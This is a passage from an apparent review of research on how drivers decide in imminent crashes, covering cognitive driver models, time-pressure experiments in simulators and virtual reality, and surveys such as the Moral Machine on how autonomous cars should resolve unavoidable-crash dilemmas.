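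The simulated driver's steering was less lifelike. People steered sooner when the other car only partly entered their lane than when it cut sharply across. The simulated driver did not, and steered at least half a second later than people typically did when the car only partly entered the lane. Schumann and colleagues suggest that people differ in how much they like braking and swerving, which a single set of preferences cannot capture.

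They had set the model's parameters by hand to match these two scenarios. For the third test they kept the values fixed and used a Canadian simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues, in which a car turns right on a red light into the path of a driver who has priority. The car starts from a standstill in one version and never stops in the other, with 26 people in each.

Like the human drivers, the simulated driver avoided most crashes with the car that started from a standstill and often hit the one that never stopped. Its median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of theirs. In the harder version, it crashed slightly less often than people did, about a tenth of whom hit the other car without visibly reacting, possibly because they were distracted. Its reaction times also varied less than people's, as expected when one simulated driver represents 26 people.

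This is good evidence that the model captures something general about timing, though the third test was not entirely free of adjustment. Schumann and colleagues programmed the relevant norms separately for each scenario, so they had to tell the simulated driver that cars turning on red should yield. Removing the bias towards norms let her avoid nearly every crash at the intersection, so this piece of hand-written knowledge was important to the result. (Four of the seven authors worked at Waymo, which also funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) now uses a model of this kind as a benchmark for collision avoidance.)

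### Goals and limits in the driving model

Schumann and colleagues chose the simulated driver's goals in advance. The goals are to keep her speed, stay in her lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe distance and not crash. The model applies a penalty of 1,000 per step for driving on a lane line or in the oncoming lane, and 15,000 for leaving the road. It doesn't include bystanders, so it makes no prediction about a driver who must choose between her own life and a pedestrian's.

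The comparison with human drivers is better evidence for the model's limits than for its goals. Schumann and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time without changing the goals, and this often made the simulated driver better than people at avoiding crashes. Without accumulation, it reacted almost at once and escaped every car that failed to stop at the intersection. Without uncertainty about the other vehicle's path, it avoided every crash in both the intersection and oncoming-car scenarios. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, however, the driver without accumulation braked to a standstill too early and could no longer steer out of the way. The simulated driver needed these limits to crash as often as people do. But the tests cannot confirm that real drivers want to avoid crashes, because the model assumes that they do.

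Some preferences also remain almost unmeasured. The preprint set the cost of leaving the road at 5,000, a third of the final figure. When Schumann and colleagues varied only this cost in the final model, the fit to human behaviour did not change significantly. In these scenarios, drivers would look much the same whether their aversion to leaving the road was strong or mild.

Even small changes to the collision cost made the fit clearly worse, but this does not measure how much people mind crashing. In a conflict, the collision cost makes up most of the surprise, which the model multiplies by λ, so doubling the cost and halving λ would leave the moment of re-planning almost unchanged. Schumann and colleagues varied one parameter at a time, so their analysis cannot show how far a change in one could make up for a change in the other. The trade-off between crashing and braking hard carries some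 information about preferences, but reaction times alone cannot distinguish a driver who minds crashing more from one who processes evidence faster.

### Imagining the worst outcomes first

Limited time also affects which outcomes a person thinks of. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, ask which outcomes someone should imagine if she has time for only a few. They apply resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited time and computing power. A resource-rational person may still make a poor choice, but no other procedure she could run in the time would do better on average.

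A person making the decision could imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability and average their utilities. This estimate is right on average but fails badly when disasters are rare. Lieder and colleagues give the example of a one-in-a-million disaster, such as one that might result from riding a motorcycle without a helmet. The person would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of imagining it.

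The error in her estimate has two parts, a systematic bias and the random variation that comes from having few samples. As she imagines more outcomes, the squared bias shrinks much faster than the variation, so Lieder and colleagues look for the sampling rule that minimises the variation. That rule is

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|

where q(o) is how often she should imagine outcome o, p(o) is its probability, and Δu(o) is how much better or worse it is than not acting. E[Δu] is the average of these gains and losses. Since this average is the very thing she is trying to estimate, she has to guess it, and a simple guess is zero. She then imagines each outcome in proportion to p(o) × |Δu(o)|. Lieder and colleagues call this utility-weighted sampling.

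She imagines extreme outcomes too often, so she corrects for this by giving each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|Δu(o)|. The size of each gain or loss then cancels out of the sum, leaving only its sign. To decide, she checks whether the good outcomes she imagined outnumber the bad ones.

Suppose a driver can swerve onto a grass verge to avoid denting her car. With probability 0.99 the verge is empty and she gains 1. With probability 0.01 she kills someone hidden behind a hedge, an outcome she values at −1,000. The expected gain is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so she should stay on the road. Under utility-weighted sampling, the death comes to mind with probability 10/(10 + 0.99), or 91 per cent.

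| Outcomes she can imagine | Stays on the road, sampling by probability | Stays on the road, utility-weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 91% |
| 3 | 3% | 98% |

The bias can also lead her to the wrong choice. If the chance of someone behind the hedge is one in 2,000, the expected gain from swerving is about +0.5, so she should swerve. With one imagined outcome she still refuses a third of the time, because the death still comes to mind that often. Each of these mistakes loses her only 0.5 in expectation, compared with 9 for a mistaken swerve in the first case.

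The bias is more of a problem for anyone inferring the driver's values from her choices. An expected-utility agent who refused to swerve when the chance of the death was one in 2,000 would have to value that death at −1,999 or worse. An analyst who assumed the driver was such an agent would double her actual figure, because the analyst would attribute to her values a refusal that was partly due to what came to mind.

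Her goals enter this model through the utilities, which determine what she thinks of and whether it counts for or against the action. The main limit is the number of outcomes she can imagine. (A second parameter adds noise to how she represents their value.)

The theory has some support outside driving. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and kept the 78 who passed attention checks. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. Rarity might also explain this difference, since murder is far rarer than headaches and people might overestimate anything rare. Lieder and colleagues respond by citing earlier work in which people remembered extreme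 outcomes more often than moderate ones that were equally frequent.

It is less clear that the rule works in a crash. To imagine extreme outcomes first, a person must know which ones are extreme before she has thought about them. Lieder and colleagues propose that she knows this from memory, because extreme experiences leave stronger traces. Few drivers remember hitting a pedestrian, although they may have heard or read about it. A driver who has not noticed a pedestrian is also unlikely to imagine hitting him, however she samples outcomes.

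### Can these models fit any behaviour?

A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce nearly any behaviour, so a good fit may be weak evidence of how a driver decides. Bontje and colleagues found accumulation models with up to about twenty parameters fitted together, and warn that the signal, threshold, starting point and delay can compensate for one another. One group fitted overtaking decisions using only falling thresholds, then found a year later that a fixed threshold explained the same data about as well.

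Models with quite different mechanisms can also match similar behaviour. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) simulates a driver who keeps perceived risk below a set level. The simulated driver's behaviour agreed with published findings on seven kinds of driving, including obstacle avoidance, overtaking and oncoming traffic. This agreement cannot show whether real drivers limit risk or accumulate surprise.

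The best protection is to test a model on data that was not used to fit it. Only ten of the 28 publications in the review did this with an accumulation model. In one, accumulation predicted drivers' response times that had been left out of the fitting better than fixed perceptual thresholds did. The intersection test by Schumann and colleagues is among the more convincing successes. They tuned thirteen parameters by hand, trying only three or four values for most, and the model still predicted both the crashes and the reaction times in a new setting.

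Independent measurements can also help test a model. In a study of pedestrians crossing a road, the best-fitting model represented mental load as a weaker response to the evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this. The recordings were not used to fit the model, so adjusting its parameters could not have produced the agreement.

The objection is therefore weaker against these models as accounts of timing than as accounts of values. Reaction times and crash rates can show that a claim about limits is wrong. For example, they showed that left-turning drivers did not behave as a fixed threshold predicts. A claim about values is much harder to disprove with a single manoeuvre, because changing the model's limits can usually produce the same manoeuvre as changing its goals.

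To separate people's values from the limits on their decision-making, an experimenter has to vary the time available as well as the people at risk. If hurry only lowers the threshold for deciding, choices should move towards an even split and never past it. If most hurried people choose what most unhurried people reject, a lower threshold can't be the full explanation. One possible cause is a head start for the habitual response, which should show most strongly in the fastest answers. Another is a real difference in how people value lives under pressure, which should also show in the slower answers.

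## Does time pressure change whom people choose to spare?

Time pressure could change people's choices in a crash dilemma for three reasons. They might value lives differently when rushed. They might have the same values but make more mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or taking an old woman for a young one. Or they might make no moral choice and just steer away from the first thing they notice.

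If time pressure changes people's values, it could reverse some of their choices. If it causes mistakes, it should weaken every preference, even one that nobody disputes, such as the preference for hitting nothing over hitting a child. If people under time pressure make no moral choice, it should matter little who stands in each lane.

### One second or four

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road. In each trial, an obstacle came out of a wall of fog in each lane, and the participant chose a lane with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups, plus an empty lane as a check. People had 4 seconds to choose in one block of nine trials and 1 second in another. A rising tone signalled how much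 time was left. They could not brake, and they lost control of the car about 15 metres before impact.

Most participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The analysis excluded one person who misunderstood the task and three whose choices mostly contradicted the fitted model. Excluding those three makes the model look slightly more accurate and would also hide anyone with truly unusual values.

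When one lane is empty, hitting the obstacle in the other is almost certainly a mistake. Participants did this in 2.8 per cent of such trials when they had 4 seconds and in 12.0 per cent when they had 1 second. Someone pressing keys at random would do it half the time. Each person met an empty lane only about once per block, so each rate is based on roughly 100 trials, and the 2.8 per cent rate reflects only about three mistakes.

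Sütfeld and colleagues then fitted three models, all versions of the logistic rule with b in effect set to 1. In the obstacle model, the advantage of driving in the left lane is the value of whatever stands in the right lane minus the value of whatever stands in the left, plus one term for the car's starting lane and another for a general preference between left and right. With 4 seconds to decide, for example, the fitted value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65 per cent chance of survival when a trial has one in each lane. The pairing model estimates a separate number for every pair of obstacles, and the category model gives all the obstacles in a category the same value.

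| Model | What gets its own number | Parameters | Accuracy with 4 s | Accuracy with 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | each of 153 pairs | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | each obstacle and the empty lane | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Category | empty lane, objects, animals, people, groups | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The accuracy figures are for trials left out of the fitting. The pairing model is the only one that allows preferences to run in a circle. When people had 4 seconds, its fit showed such a circle, with the goat spared over the boar, the boar over the deer and the deer over the goat. There were only about six trials for each pair, so the circle may well be due to chance. The pairing model also predicted the left-out trials worse than the two simpler models, which again suggests that it was fitting noise.

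The category model did almost as well as the obstacle model with about a third of the parameters, so most of the 92 per cent accuracy comes from broad distinctions, such as sparing people over animals. We can infer little from that accuracy about how people choose between one person and another, which is the harder question for anyone who wants a car to learn from people's choices.

With 1 second to choose, accuracy fell from about 92 to 81 per cent and the range of fitted values halved. A statistical test showed that the fitted values differed between the two conditions (p = 0.037). This could mean that hurried people see less difference between a man and a deer. But wrong key presses also pull the fitted values together, even if nobody's values have changed. The 11-point drop in accuracy is also close to the 9-point rise in avoidable hits. Sütfeld and colleagues say they cannot tell from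 their data whether hurried decisions were less clear-cut or contained more errors.

Participants' choices between men and women appeared to reverse under greater time pressure. With 4 seconds to decide, they sacrificed the man in four of five direct comparisons, but with 1 second they saved him in four of seven. Twelve trials are far too few to show that time pressure changes how people value men and women, and Sütfeld and colleagues also advise caution about these results.

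People with 4 seconds also tended to stay in the lane where they started. This effect was small compared with the differences between categories. With two obstacles of equal value, they would stay about 62 per cent of the time, according to the fitted estimate. With 1 second, this bias disappeared and people changed lanes more often. They swerved into the more valued obstacle about as often as they stayed in its lane, so their extra mistakes did not come from failing to react in time.

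### Changing the method instead of the time

The headset or keyboard used in a study might itself affect people's choices. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared virtual reality with other ways of presenting dilemmas. In their first study, 85 people saw dilemmas both as a rendered street and as plain text. About half wore a headset and had roughly 4 seconds to answer, while the others used an ordinary screen and had no time limit.

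The method made little difference. In all conditions people saved children in about 90 per cent of trials and elderly people in about 10 per cent. The four-second limit hardly constrained people, because those with unlimited time gave between 72 and 82 per cent of their answers within the same limits.

Real time pressure weakened some preferences about whom to spare. In the second study, 93 people wearing headsets had either about 4 seconds to choose or much less (1.2 seconds for the rendered street and 1.6 for the text). With less time, the preference for saving the young and the preference against saving the elderly both shrank by roughly a third. The preference for saving women shrank by a similar proportion, but the evidence for that was inconclusive.

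Random mistakes would produce this pattern, since they weaken all preferences together. A change in values could only do so if hurried people happened to care less about age and sex to about the same degree. I think mistakes are the better explanation. People may have pressed the wrong key, misjudged someone's age or run out of time to weigh the two victims. Some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly people from younger adults in the rendered street, so when hurried they may have chosen before they could act on any preference about age.

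The tendency to stay in lane was about the same with and without time pressure in this study, so its disappearance in 2017 may have been due to chance.

### Hurried moral judgements

According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, quick emotional responses favour rules such as "do not kill" (deontological judgements), while slower reasoning favours the least total harm (utilitarian judgements). If so, people under time pressure should be less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, especially when they would have to push that person off a bridge.

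An experiment by Suter and Hertwig in 2011 supported this. As Sütfeld and colleagues describe it, one group had to answer within 8 seconds and another had to think for 3 minutes first. The hurried group gave fewer utilitarian answers to dilemmas like the bridge. A second experiment, in which people were told either to answer intuitively or to deliberate, had a similar result. The samples were small, with 67 and 80 people.

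*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of the theory, describes an earlier experiment in which Greene and his colleagues kept participants busy by having them watch a stream of digits for the number 5 while they answered. This slowed their utilitarian answers, which fits the theory, but it didn't change what they chose.

Most larger studies have not found that time pressure makes people give fewer utilitarian answers. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested about 1,100 people. Those under time pressure gave utilitarian answers to 48.6 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 45.3 per cent for those who had to wait before answering. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the predicted effect.

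*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants in total. Some used time limits, while others tired people out, distracted them or told them how to think. On average, the treatments moved judgements by 0.06 standard deviations in the direction the theory predicts, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.12. Small studies with contrary results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this changed the estimate to −0.02 or −0.11, depending on the method. The theory's defenders can point to the studies that checked whether their treatment had worked, where the effect was just significant but still very small, at 0.11.

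Rehren included only studies of judgements about what someone should do, and excluded studies of behaviour or of which outcome people would prefer. His result makes a general shift towards rules under time pressure unlikely, but it doesn't directly cover a driver's choice of lane.

### Passenger or pedestrian

The best evidence that time pressure changes values comes from *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), which reports seven studies using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. An automated car could either kill whoever was crossing the road or hit a barrier and kill whoever was inside. Participants imagined themselves as the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer, then chose what the car should do. In four of the six online studies, some participants had 5 seconds to answer and others had 30.

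In the first study there was one pedestrian and one passenger. Hurried people sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5 per cent of the time and unhurried people 36.5 per cent. Random errors cannot explain this, because they would have moved the hurried answers towards 50 per cent. Adding a second passenger made the gap wider, as the percentages of people who sacrificed the pedestrian show:

| Imagined role | One passenger, 5 s | One passenger, 30 s | Two passengers, 5 s | Two passengers, 30 s |
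|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17% | 24% | 4% | 60% |
| Passenger | 22% | 41% | 29% | 50% |
| Observer | 22% | 29% | 26% | 42% |

In the first row, where two passengers were at risk, most unhurried people in the pedestrian's role sacrificed the pedestrian, but almost no hurried people did.

But these figures have a serious weakness. The survey software let people answer after the timer ran out, so Frank and colleagues removed anyone who took more than 7 seconds in the hurried group or less than 7 in the unhurried group. In the first study, they removed a quarter of the sample. These exclusions sort people by how fast they naturally decide. If quick deciders tend to spare the pedestrian however much time they have, the exclusions would create a gap between the groups even if time pressure had no effect.

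The seventh study avoided this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people answered 84 dilemmas each, and the software enforced a limit of 5 or 60 seconds. As observers, hurried people sacrificed the pedestrians 39 per cent of the time and unhurried people 50 per cent. As passengers, they did so 55 and 58 per cent of the time. Overall, hurry multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 0.71, a weaker effect than the 0.44 in the first study. The uncertainty is probably greater than the published interval of 0.65 to 0.79, because the regression seems to treat all 10,752 answers as independent although they came from 128 people.

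Frank and colleagues conclude that hurried people follow a deontological rule. They may be right, but with one life on each side a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, so sparing the pedestrian doesn't by itself show that someone rejects utilitarianism. People also learn early never to hit a pedestrian, and that rule may come to mind first. In an accumulation model, this would be a starting point closer to sparing the pedestrian, with no change in values. Hurried people may also have paid less attention to the number of passengers. In the table, a second passenger made unhurried observers 13 points more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian, but hurried observers only 4 points more likely. In the passenger's role, however, the increase was nearly the same with and without time pressure.

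The role people imagined themselves in mattered more than time pressure. In the laboratory study, taking the passenger's role instead of the pedestrian's nearly tripled the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians. In the fifth study, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back roughly doubled the odds that people would save him, even though the car was driving itself in both cases. If people's answers depend this much on where someone is sitting, an 11-point shift under time pressure is weak evidence of a second set of values.

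### Judging and acting

Frank and colleagues asked all their participants what a car should do. People may act differently when they hold the controls, and virtual reality lets researchers test this without hurting anyone. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on the subject. The largest gaps between judgment and action are in the bridge dilemma. In one experiment with 40 people, 70 per cent of those in virtual reality pushed the man off the bridge, while 20 per cent of those who read about the case called pushing him acceptable. Both groups had 10 seconds, so time pressure did not cause the difference.

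Driving dilemmas show a much smaller gap, as the 2019 comparison of headsets and text found. One likely reason is that people facing the bridge dilemma must choose between following a rule and getting a better outcome, whereas in most driving dilemmas they only choose which of two victims to hit.

Pucci and Gagliardi conclude that time pressure makes people less utilitarian in traffic dilemmas, but they misread the 2019 study they list as an example. Its hurried trials set one person against another, so neither choice saved more lives. Pucci and Gagliardi also report a 2023 experiment with 60 people, in which drivers with 5 seconds to decide sacrificed themselves to save a pedestrian more often than drivers with 30 seconds. This agrees with Frank and colleagues' results. Together, the two studies make it plausible that people shift somewhat towards protecting pedestrians when they have about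 5 seconds.

Some critics doubt that virtual reality measures real action at all. In the 2017 study, for instance, participants steered with a keyboard and had no idea why they were in the car. Unlike drivers on the road, they heard a countdown tone and knew that every trial would bring two obstacles.

### When the crash comes as a surprise

People in virtual cars nearly always save the larger group when they have about 4 seconds and a clear choice. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people chose between hitting one adult and hitting several. Only 7 hit the larger group when it had two or six people, and 12 did when it had four.

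Drivers who did not expect a dilemma did far worse. In *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) had 32 people drive a simulator at 45 miles per hour. The screen went black several times, as if the driver were glancing away from the road. Then five pedestrians appeared out of fog in the driver's lane, two seconds ahead. Half of the drivers had one pedestrian in the other lane, and 43 per cent of these drivers swerved and hit that person instead of the five. For the other half, the other lane was empty, but only 10 of 16 moved into it.

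The other six hit five people when they could have avoided hitting anyone, a result that no one with plausible values would prefer. Drivers who hit the five also agreed about as strongly as the rest that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because everyone had instructions to stay in the right-hand lane. Two seconds can be enough for people who are ready. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of an automated vehicle and could move it to the other lane. They generally avoided the group of five, although the pedestrians appeared only one to three seconds before impact.

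*Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) came closest to the case of the driver and the oncoming truck. Sixteen people drove a simulator for 10 to 15 minutes without incident. Then a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into their lane, and their brakes stopped working. The drivers could carry on into the truck, swerve right into barriers or swerve left into the bus. Nine swerved left, three swerved right and four did not swerve. Fourteen of the 16 also pressed the brake pedal.

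Afterwards, the drivers described what had happened, and none called it an ethical choice. They then watched a video of the scene and picked the response they considered most ethical. Eleven picked one that spared the bus, but only seven had spared it while driving. Half the drivers had acted in line with their later answer. Of the rest, six had hit the bus and later chose to spare it, while two had done the reverse. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), so the experiment does not show that drivers in general are more likely to hit a bus than to approve of hitting it later.

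The actions of 50 per cent of the drivers matched their later answers, and about 48 per cent would have matched by chance if the two were unrelated. A sample of 16 people is too small to rule out a moderate connection, but there is no sign of one. Pradhan and colleagues add that some drivers may not have noticed that the other vehicle was a school bus, because they were watching the truck.

A follow-up experiment tested whether drivers were responding to the bus at all. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, had 31 students face six versions of the scene. In three, the truck pulled out from behind the bus, so a driver could spare the bus by going straight on or turning right. In the other three, the bus pulled out from behind the truck, and sparing it meant turning left. The students spared the bus 80 per cent of the time in the first arrangement and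 40 per cent in the second, and they swerved right about twice as often as left. Drivers who cared mainly about the bus would be expected to spare it about equally often in both arrangements.

The order of the scenes, which was the same for everyone, may explain some of this gap, and the bus was a city bus with no visible passengers. Drivers did not consistently spare the bus more often when they had more time. They spared it in 44 per cent of cases when both vehicles were in view for 4 seconds, 74 per cent at 5 seconds and 61 per cent at 7. Drivers do not simply turn right by reflex, since most of those in Pradhan and colleagues' study went left.

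Time pressure clearly causes more mistakes. The evidence that it also changes values is weak and limited to people who have about 5 seconds to consider a picture or a scene. The few small experiments on sudden crashes fit best with the third possibility, that many drivers make no moral choice at all. A larger study could test this by replacing the bus with an empty van without telling the drivers. If they hit the van as often as the bus, their steering would not show how they value the passengers.

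## What do people say a car should do when a crash is unavoidable?

People answering a survey about crashes can usually think for as long as they like, so their answers should contain fewer mistakes caused by hurry. But these answers are stated preferences, and they can change with the wording of a question or the options it offers. Since 2015 researchers have asked about the same few conflicts in many ways, and some answers have been much more consistent than others.

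### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that might sacrifice their own passengers. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to kill its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian.

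Fewer people wanted to own such a car. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that minimises deaths was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that always protects its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. A program that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

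Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and a person doesn't know which of the eleven she will be. Her chance of dying is 10 in 11 if the car protects its passenger and 1 in 11 if it minimises deaths, so she should want the second kind of car. But a buyer knows that she will be the passenger whenever her own car is in such a crash, and her purchase doesn't change what other people's cars do when she is on foot. She is safest if her car protects her and everyone else's minimises deaths.

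A law could require every automated car to minimise deaths, but respondents disliked that too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the law could lead to more deaths if automated cars are safer than human drivers and people put off buying them. The warning holds only if people act as they say they will, and in 2015 almost none of them had any experience of such cars. Bonnefon and colleagues also say the gap may not last.

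### Nine preferences from 40 million choices

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked about far more than the number of deaths. The Moral Machine website gave visitors 13 dilemmas per session, each with two groups of up to five characters, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas covered nine dimensions: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, high or low social status, pedestrians crossing legally or illegally, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. These allow about 26 million combinations, so each person could answer only a tiny fraction. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which varies several features at random and then works out the average effect of each.

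Suppose visitors face 1,000 dilemmas in which they can spare either a young person or an old one, and the website randomly picks which of the two is crossing illegally. Crossing illegally counts against each about equally often, so its effect cancels out over many dilemmas. If visitors spare the young person 745 times and the old person 255 times, the effect of age is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is the figure Awad and colleagues found.

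An effect of this kind combines how many people have a preference with how strongly they hold it. For example, a hypothetical effect of 0.2 in favour of women could mean that everyone leans slightly towards women and spares them 60 per cent of the time, or that one visitor in five always spares the woman while the rest ignore gender. Both produce the same average, but in the second case most people do not want gender to count.

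Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The characters they spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They had a less strong preference for sparing people who were crossing legally, and only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving. Among visitors who answered questions about themselves, no preference reversed with age, gender, education, income, politics or religion.

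Answers varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how their residents answered. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in a cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in one made up largely of Latin American countries. People in more individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives saved.

The visitors were volunteers, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues argue that the answers are still informative because they are consistent with known cultural differences.

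### From answers to a decision rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed that a car could use these answers to decide what to do. They used 18.25 million Moral Machine comparisons by 1.3 million people to model each person's preferences. The model represents an outcome as a list of features, x, such as the number of victims and their ages. Each voter has a list of weights, β, with one weight for each feature. Her average value for the outcome is β·x, which is found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

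Each time she considers an outcome, its value varies at random around this average, with a variance of 1/2. The difference between two outcomes then has a variance of 1, so the probability that she prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the logistic rule, this amount of noise corresponds to a b of about 1.7. A computer looks for the weights that best fit each voter's answers.

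Noothigattu and colleagues then average the weights of all the voters to get a single summary model. When a car meets a dilemma, they use this model to simulate an electorate, in which the share of voters with a given ranking equals the probability of that ranking. Voting rules often disagree, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in this model the common ones all accept the outcome with the highest average value as a winner. The car can therefore skip the vote, calculate β·x for each option and choose the highest. They would use this method only if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

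Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two voters each value outcome A above outcome B by 0.2, and a third values B above A by 1. Two of the three usually choose A, but the average is 0.2 in B's favour, so B wins with 58 per cent of the simulated vote. The third voter has more influence because her preference is stronger. But the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so a preference counts as strong when a voter expresses it consistently. Someone who often clicks on the wrong picture therefore gets smaller weights and less influence.

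Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that averaging also disadvantages minorities, who win less than their share of disputes and fall further short the more they disagree with the majority. They imagine two groups, each with a single set of weights, and treat each set as an arrow. If the arrows are 90 degrees apart, the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas. With a minority of 30 per cent, the average arrow lies 23 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins 23/90, or 26 per cent, of the disputes. At 150 degrees, it wins only 13 per cent.

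This assumes that everyone reports honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that if the groups can exaggerate, the majority wins every dispute whenever the reports reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither group gains by changing its report. They argue that the problem would remain in real populations, which are more varied than two uniform groups.

The individual models also rely on very little data. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country because each respondent made only 13 comparisons, too few to model one person accurately. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats each country as a single voter, with 24 weights. Pooling makes the estimates steadier but hides disagreement within a country, where minorities may need protection most.

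### Equal treatment as a third option

The Moral Machine did not offer the option of ignoring age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to say which group a car should kill to save the other, while the rest could also choose to treat the two groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did.

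To show why forced choices can mislead, Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might show a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with cars that choose victims by race.

The two figures for gender are compatible. A respondent may think that gender should play no part, yet save the woman when forced to choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. This respondent counts as a vote for women in the forced question and for equality in the other. A forced choice can therefore produce a large majority even when each person's preference is very slight.

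In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and his colleagues first point out that Moral Machine visitors could ignore age by always choosing on some other basis, such as keeping the car on course. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been near zero.

They also object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey, because the first two options mention killing but "treat equally" does not. That option could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study of 843 people, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. For gender, it was still 92.6 per cent.

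The reply also includes new data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who, after their 13 dilemmas, chose to set a slider for each of the nine dimensions, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Their answers confirmed four strong preferences: for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. On gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers, the most common answer was equal treatment. The answers clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only on social status, where visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

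Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's earlier preference, which may have pulled the answers towards those given in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only the people who had moved the slider in question, but those people may still have left it too close to where it started. The result for status is more convincing because people had to move the slider away from their earlier answers to give it.

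The two sides agree about more than the dispute suggests, because both find that people want a car to save more lives and to ignore gender and status. They disagree mainly about age. They differ less on lawfulness, since 53.1 per cent of people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to favour those who obey the law.

### Several meanings of "equal"

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "treat equally" is too vague to program. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve and kill a man instead. Choosing at random and always staying on course both ignore gender, but only choosing at random gives the two people an equal chance of surviving.

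They suggest that people want impartiality, which means that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Impartiality alone doesn't determine what a car should do, so the car needs a further rule, and the choice of rule can matter a lot. Suppose a car will kill a mother and child unless it swerves, and swerving either way kills only one of them. A rule of staying on course would kill both. Choosing at random among all three paths would kill both a third of the time. A sensible designer would have the car rule out the path that kills both and then choose at random between the other two.

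Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about dilemmas of gender, status and age, with one of three impartial rules as the third option. Respondents chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61 per cent when the car would alternate between the two kinds of victim. The results for gender and age diverge sharply across all these methods:

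| | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
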